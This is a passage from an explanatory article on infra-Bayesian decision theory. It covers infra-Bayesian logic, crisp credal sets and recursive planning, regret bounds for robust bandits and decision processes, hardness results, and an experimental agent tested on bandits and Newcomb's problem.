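They also consider keeping only the maximal points of the transformed belief, which would avoid the principle. But a more detailed description of the world would then not always give a more informative belief, which they expect to interfere with learning. Switching to the version restricted to mass 1 wouldn't help, because shrinking α doesn't change a candidate's total mass.

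About a year after publication, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection, and said that every solution she knew required biting "a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) keeps the philosophical view that whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation, but its new definitions remove the monotonicity requirement. The post describes that requirement as the biggest limitation of the original theory.

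### Ultracontributions as a logic

Later work on *infra bayesian logic* uses homogeneous ultracontributions as the predicates of a formal language. One purpose is to measure how long a description each hypothesis needs, so that an agent can give more weight in its prior to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

In this logic, "and" is the intersection of two sets, and "or" is the convex hull of their union. Any two ultracontributions share at least the zero measure, so "and" always produces another ultracontribution. The intersection of two contradictory predicates contains only the zero measure, which represents "false". By contrast, two credal sets that share no distribution have an empty intersection.

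The logic is weaker than ordinary logic because "and" doesn't distribute over "or". Let A be the predicate that a coin is fair, B that it lands heads for certain, and C that it lands tails for certain. "B or C" is complete ignorance about the coin, so "A and (B or C)" is A, which contains the fair distribution. But "A and B" contains only measures on heads with mass at most ½, and "A and C" contains only measures on tails with mass at most ½. Combining these with "or" gives only measures with total mass at most ½, so "(A and B) or (A and C)" doesn't contain the fair distribution.

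Infinite spaces cause more trouble because conjunction can be discontinuous on them. Suppose one predicate is certainty of the number ½ − 1/n and another is certainty of ½ + 1/n. For every n, they contradict each other, so their conjunction is "false". As n grows, both approach certainty of ½, and the conjunction of that predicate with itself is certainty of ½, not "false".

The bridge transform has a similar problem. Suppose a pointer shows 0 if a program outputs 0, and 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n, the pointer reveals the output, so the program must be running. In the limit the pointer shows 0 either way, so the program need not be running. Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform is continuous on finite spaces, where this can't happen.

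*infra bayesian logic* explores a fix that again uses mass below 1. Certainty of a number x would also include certainty of any number at distance d from x, with mass 1/(1 + d). The two predicates above then share the number ½ with mass 1/(1 + 1/n), which tends to 1 as n grows, so the jump disappears.

The repair restricts the loss functions an agent can use and makes the predicates depend on how distance is measured. It also fails a further requirement, meant to keep repeated operations under control, that no operation magnify distances between predicates. In one example, changing each input by ½ changes the conjunction by at least 2/3. No working version of the logic was found for predicates about other predicates, which involve infinite spaces even if the original space is finite. The simpler first-order version does work on finite sets and can describe decision processes with finitely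 many states.

Physicalism also has a use outside decision theory. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses it to develop an interpretation of quantum mechanics based on which computations the universe runs, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

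## Why does the learning theory work mostly with crisp sets?

A learner that acts over many steps needs to plan from its current position without tracking the rewards it has already received. Crisp beliefs allow this because constants and positive factors can both be moved outside the expectation: h(c + af) = c + a·h(f). The main regret bounds for infra-Bayesian learners all use credal sets, and several use an even narrower class.

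### Planning one step at a time

Suppose an agent's utility is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₙ is the reward at step n and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. After n steps the agent has collected some total c. Let G be the discounted sum of the remaining rewards, counted from the present step. If the agent's belief h about the future is crisp, then

h(c + γⁿG) = c + γⁿ·h(G).

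Neither c nor γⁿ depends on what the agent does next, so it can ignore both and maximise h(G).

This leads to a recursive equation for decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy and Appel's version replaces these probabilities with a crisp infrakernel, which gives each state s and action a a credal set K(s, a). Let V(s) be the highest worst-case value the agent can secure from state s. Then

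V(s) = max over a of [min over μ in K(s, a) of μ(r + γV)],

where r is the reward for the step and V is taken at the next state.

For example, a machine earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.6 at low speed. It breaks with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 after each step at full speed, and between 0 and 0.1 after each step at low speed. A broken machine never earns anything again. Murphy always picks the highest probability of breaking. If γ = 0.9, the value V of always running at full speed satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, so V is about 1.82. For low speed, V = 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 3.16. The agent therefore runs the machine at low speed.

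In larger problems, one can start with any guess for V and repeatedly substitute it into the right-hand side. Crisp beliefs are 1-Lipschitz, so each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the guesses converge. With a Lipschitz constant of 3, the factor could be as large as 3γ, and the errors could grow.

### What goes wrong without crispness

A two-step process is enough to show the problem. The first step gives the agent a reward c, which is either 0 or ½. In the second step, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a bet that yields 1 on outcome 1 and nothing on outcome 0. The second reward counts half as much as the first.

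The table gives the value of the bet, then the value of the sure reward, under four beliefs about the outcome. The column "second step alone" leaves out the discount and the earlier reward, as the recursive equation does when it evaluates V at the second step.

| Belief h(f) | Second step alone | Total, c = 0 | Total, c = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| crisp: min(¾f(0) + ¼f(1), ¼f(0) + ¾f(1)) | 0.25, 0.60 | 0.125, 0.30 | 0.625, 0.80 |
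| C-additive: min(f(1), f(0) + ½) | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.80 |
| homogeneous: min(3f(0), f(1)) | 0, 0.60 | 0, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.80 |
| cohomogeneous: min(f(1), ½f(0) + ½) | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.75, 0.80 |

With the crisp belief, the agent prefers the sure reward in every column. With the C-additive belief, discounting reverses the preference, and the earlier reward makes no further difference. With the homogeneous belief, discounting doesn't change the preference, but an earlier win of ½ makes the agent switch to the bet. With the cohomogeneous belief, discounting makes the agent switch to the bet, and an earlier win of ½ makes it switch back to the sure reward.

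The recursive equation therefore gives the wrong plan for the C-additive belief. It selects the sure reward in the second step, with a value of 0.3 (half of 0.6) when c = 0, but the bet would have secured 0.5.

An agent with such beliefs can still plan correctly if it treats the date and its accumulated reward as part of the state. But this can make the problem much larger. If the reward at each step is 0 or 1 and γ = ½, there are 2ⁿ possible totals after n steps. With a C-additive belief, the agent only needs to add the date to the state.

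### A credal set for each action

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm x an unknown credal set M(x) over outcomes. Later papers call these problems robust bandits. A hypothesis is a complete assignment M of credal sets to arms, and the learner knows a class of hypotheses that contains the true one. In each round:

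1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. Murphy picks a distribution from M(x), perhaps in response to earlier rounds.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The benchmark is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis. Regret over T rounds is

T × max over x of [min over μ in M(x) of μ(r)] − (expected total reward),

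with Murphy playing so as to make it as large as possible. If the best arm guarantees an average of 0.4, for example, a learner that earns 0.38 per round has a regret of 0.02 per round.

The learner never has to update a credal set. It sees the whole outcome of a round at once, and the next round starts with the same sets M(x). It learns which assignment M is correct, and its past rewards are constants that don't affect later choices. No observation restricts a measure to part of the outcome space, so all the masses stay at 1 and all the guaranteed utilities at 0.

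Kosoy illustrates the setting with a town that adjusts its traffic lights every day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips are unknown constants. How residents divide these trips between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights, so Kosoy leaves it to Murphy.

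Standard bandit models don't fit this example. In a stochastic bandit, each setting of the lights always produces the same distribution of traffic. In an adversarial linear bandit, conditions can change from day to day, but each day's reward must be a linear function of the setting. But drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light exceeds a certain length. The regret of Kosoy's method still grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per day tends to 0.

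The credal sets matter most when there are infinitely many arms. With finitely many, ordinary adversarial bandit algorithms already do well because they compete with the best fixed arm in hindsight. That arm does at least as well as the arm with the best worst-case value, which would have earned at least that value on average, so the algorithms also compete with the worst-case benchmark.

### Beliefs narrower than crisp

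Kosoy's bound covers only credal sets that consist of all the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations. Kosoy calls such beliefs affine. The original belief about the urn is affine because it consists of every distribution that gives red a probability of exactly 1/3. Learning that at least 15 balls are black adds an inequality, so the belief is no longer affine, though it is still crisp.

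The restriction exists mainly because it makes an upper bound on regret much easier to prove. Kosoy also found that regret is often poor, even in simple examples, when each hypothesis only puts an inequality on the expected reward.

The restriction makes it important for the learner to see more than its reward. If the reward is the only outcome, an affine belief either fixes the reward's expected value exactly or leaves it unconstrained. In the traffic example, the learner sees the number of trips on each road, so a hypothesis can fix the total number of leisure trips without fixing how people divide them among the roads.

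Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret bound has the form

Z²(1/s + 1)R√(WT).

Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, and W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values. The number s depends on the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of possible outcomes, and R measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound. If there is also a suitably defined positive gap between the best arm and the alternatives, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

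### Learning through a prediction market

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends these results from linear bandits to a general theory. Its hypotheses can assign any credal set to an action, so they are crisp but need not be affine. An action can also be a policy for a whole episode of a decision process, in which case the outcome is everything that happens in the episode.

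Their learner combines an estimator, which predicts a distribution of outcomes for each action, with a decision rule, which uses the predictions to sample an action from a suitable distribution. The distance between a prediction and a hypothesis is the distance from the prediction to the nearest member of the hypothesis's credal set. A prediction of ½ for heads is therefore at distance 0 from the hypothesis that the probability of heads lies between ¼ and ¾.

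The estimator works like a prediction market. Every hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds if they fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept falling far outside the credal set of a true hypothesis, its bettor would reliably profit and eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. So the total error relative to a true hypothesis stays small. With n hypotheses, the sum of the expected squared distances is at most ln(2n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. This is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating.

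The bettors' wealth resembles a posterior over hypotheses, but unlike the infra-Bayes posterior with g = 1, it doesn't drift towards complete ignorance when the data come from a fair coin. The bettor for complete ignorance never disagrees with the odds, so its wealth never changes.

Accuracy in this sense isn't enough for good decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 on some arm, the arm's true average is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is at distance 0 from the hypothesis, but the learner overrates the arm in every round. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. This limits the total overestimate to an amount proportional to √T.

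The decision rule must balance earning reward against gathering information. After each round, the learner drops every hypothesis whose total distance from the predictions has become too large. Its next choice must do reasonably well under all remaining hypotheses close to the current prediction, because the outcome is unlikely to distinguish between them. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret the best such choice still allows under hypotheses within roughly ε of the prediction. Total regret is at most about 2T times this coefficient, plus the total overestimate. Since the relevant ε shrinks like 1/√T, a coefficient proportional to ε gives regret proportional to √T.

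Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can keep its regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, when the coefficient is proportional to √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2).

The theory improves the bounds for two kinds of problem. The table omits logarithmic factors.

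| Problem | Earlier bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| linear bandits with affine beliefs | Z²(1/s + 1)R√(WT) | Z(1/s + 1)R√(WT) |
| decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps | H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | H√(S³AT) |

For decision processes, the new bound improves on the earlier one only after many episodes, because it depends more heavily on the number of states. The earlier bound has an extra factor of H because it doesn't limit the total reward per episode in the same way. If we ignore that factor and all constants, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions.

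The proof for decision processes relies on the additive form of the recursive equation. The set of all crisp decision processes is too large to estimate directly, so the learner uses simpler substitutes. For each state and step, a substitute has one recommended action, and its only constraint is a lower bound on the expected value of the reward plus some function of the next state. If this function is the worst-case value of the next state, the constraint is one line of the recursive equation written as an inequality. Appel and Kosoy show that every process in their class has such a substitute, and that low regret on the substitute implies low regret on the original.

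The choice of benchmark is also essential. In some robust decision processes, any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight is exponential in the episode length. The worst-case benchmark avoids this. It also rewards a learner for discovering favourable regularities. If several hypotheses are true of the environment, a learner with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the most favourable hypothesis guarantees.

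Appel and Kosoy don't address computing time, and their algorithm for decision processes isn't efficient.

### When the computation is feasible

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits for which a learner can achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and unknown linear equations connect the arm to the expected outcome. As before, the credal sets are affine. The solutions of the equations must also not come close to being tangent to the ball of outcomes. No learner can do better than order √T, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that lower bound is already known.

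The learner keeps a record of the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen so far, in the form of an ellipsoid. A penalty p(x, y) measures how poorly an outcome y of arm x fits the record. The learner chooses the arm with the highest score

min over y of [r(x, y) + λp(x, y)],

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. In effect, it assumes that Murphy will mostly repeat moves he has already shown. If Murphy never uses some of his options, the learner never discovers them, but its ignorance costs nothing.

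The learner plays the chosen arm until the average outcome is too far from the record, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. The ellipsoid grows enough each time that this happens only about log T times. Each period between enlargements adds at most about λ to the regret, and each round adds about 1/λ more, for a total of about λ·log T + T/λ over T rounds. Setting λ to √T makes both terms roughly √T. Kosoy and Pathak report that their own version of the algorithm had regret of order T^(2/3), and that the language model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T when they gave it their notes.

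Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP:

- The outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms form a general polytope.
- The equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters.

In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding that arm is easy but learning is hard.

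The result for a simplex is a serious limitation because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, such as the colours in the urn, form a simplex. Affine beliefs are therefore not enough to make learning efficient, even in some very ordinary settings.

### An agent that updates a-measures

Aryal and colleagues programmed an agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update rule, so its beliefs can stop being crisp as it makes observations. The agent handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

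In the first test, the agent had a single a-measure, so it had no Knightian uncertainty. On four two-armed bandits, it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

In another bandit, the probability of a reward could change in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, some of which chose the first arm. This is a weak comparison, and they point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The experiment also doesn't test learning, because the infra-Bayesian agent would keep pulling the second arm however often the first one did better.

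They also tested Newcomb's problem with $1 in the visible box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched to doing so at that threshold. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so again there was nothing to learn.

The most informative experiment is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky and ordinary probabilities for everything else. The Bayesian agents instead assign a prior probability to the world being risky.

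| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 0.650 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior risk 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

Regret here is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn if the true world were known, a more demanding benchmark than the worst-case value. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward. Another version explored by Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it. With the wrong prior, its median regret was almost as high, at 595.2.

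The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a badly wrong prior causes, but it does no better than a Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 99 times as high. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. Once the agent has learned which arm gives the higher reward, it avoids that arm because the trap would be there.

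Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds. Their experiments show that the full update rule can run on small problems, but don't provide a learning guarantee comparable to those for credal sets.

### Does consistent updating require more than crisp beliefs?

When Kosoy and Appel introduced the types, they said that dynamically consistent updating requires going beyond crisp beliefs. Kosoy later seemed less sure how much this matters. Another researcher had described infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets with a good update rule, which they said was necessary for guarantees in environments too complex for the agent to compute.

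Kosoy agreed that updating every distribution in a credal set separately is dynamically inconsistent. But she said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent form of the correct rule in 1993, and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was to combine imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. She doubted that the update rule was necessary for the guarantees. She wrote that a good rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice, and that she had only begun to work on those.

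She also said that it isn't clear which infradistributions the theory needs, from crisp to fully general. Physicalism seems to work better with cohomogeneous beliefs than with crisp ones, while her first results on learning pointed to affine beliefs. In infra-Bayesian logic, cohomogeneous beliefs allow "and" to be continuous, and affine beliefs might allow efficient algorithms. She thought a synthesis might be possible but didn't know of one. The later hardness results support only a cautious version of her hope for affine beliefs.

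Her reply doesn't contradict the earlier claim, which is about an agent that starts with an arbitrary credal set, observes part of an outcome and needs a new belief that agrees with its original plan. The learners with regret bounds avoid this situation. A bandit learner observes each outcome in full, and Appel and Kosoy's learner chooses its policy for an entire episode before the episode begins. The bounds also hold for each hypothesis separately, so they don't depend on a prior that later decisions would have to be consistent with.

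The recursive equation avoids the problem differently, by assuming that Murphy chooses separately in each state, as in a semidirect product. Raising the value the agent can secure from one state then never lowers the value it can secure beforehand, so the agent can choose the best action in each state separately and still have an optimal overall plan.

The rain gauge example shows what this assumption involves. When the payoff was 1 if the gauge failed, the agent planned to take the bet on rain, worth 0.60. It abandoned that plan if it conditioned each distribution separately.

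Now suppose Murphy can choose the two probabilities independently: between 0.4 and 0.8 for a reading, and between ¼ and ½ for rain after a reading. The worst case for the bet is a reading with probability 0.8 followed by rain with probability ¼, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × ¼ = 0.40. The sure 0.4 is still worth 0.52 in advance. The agent now prefers the sure 0.4 both before and after the reading, so its preferences are consistent without any guaranteed utility. But its belief no longer includes the fact that the two probabilities rise and fall together, and the value it can guarantee falls from 0.60 to 0.52.
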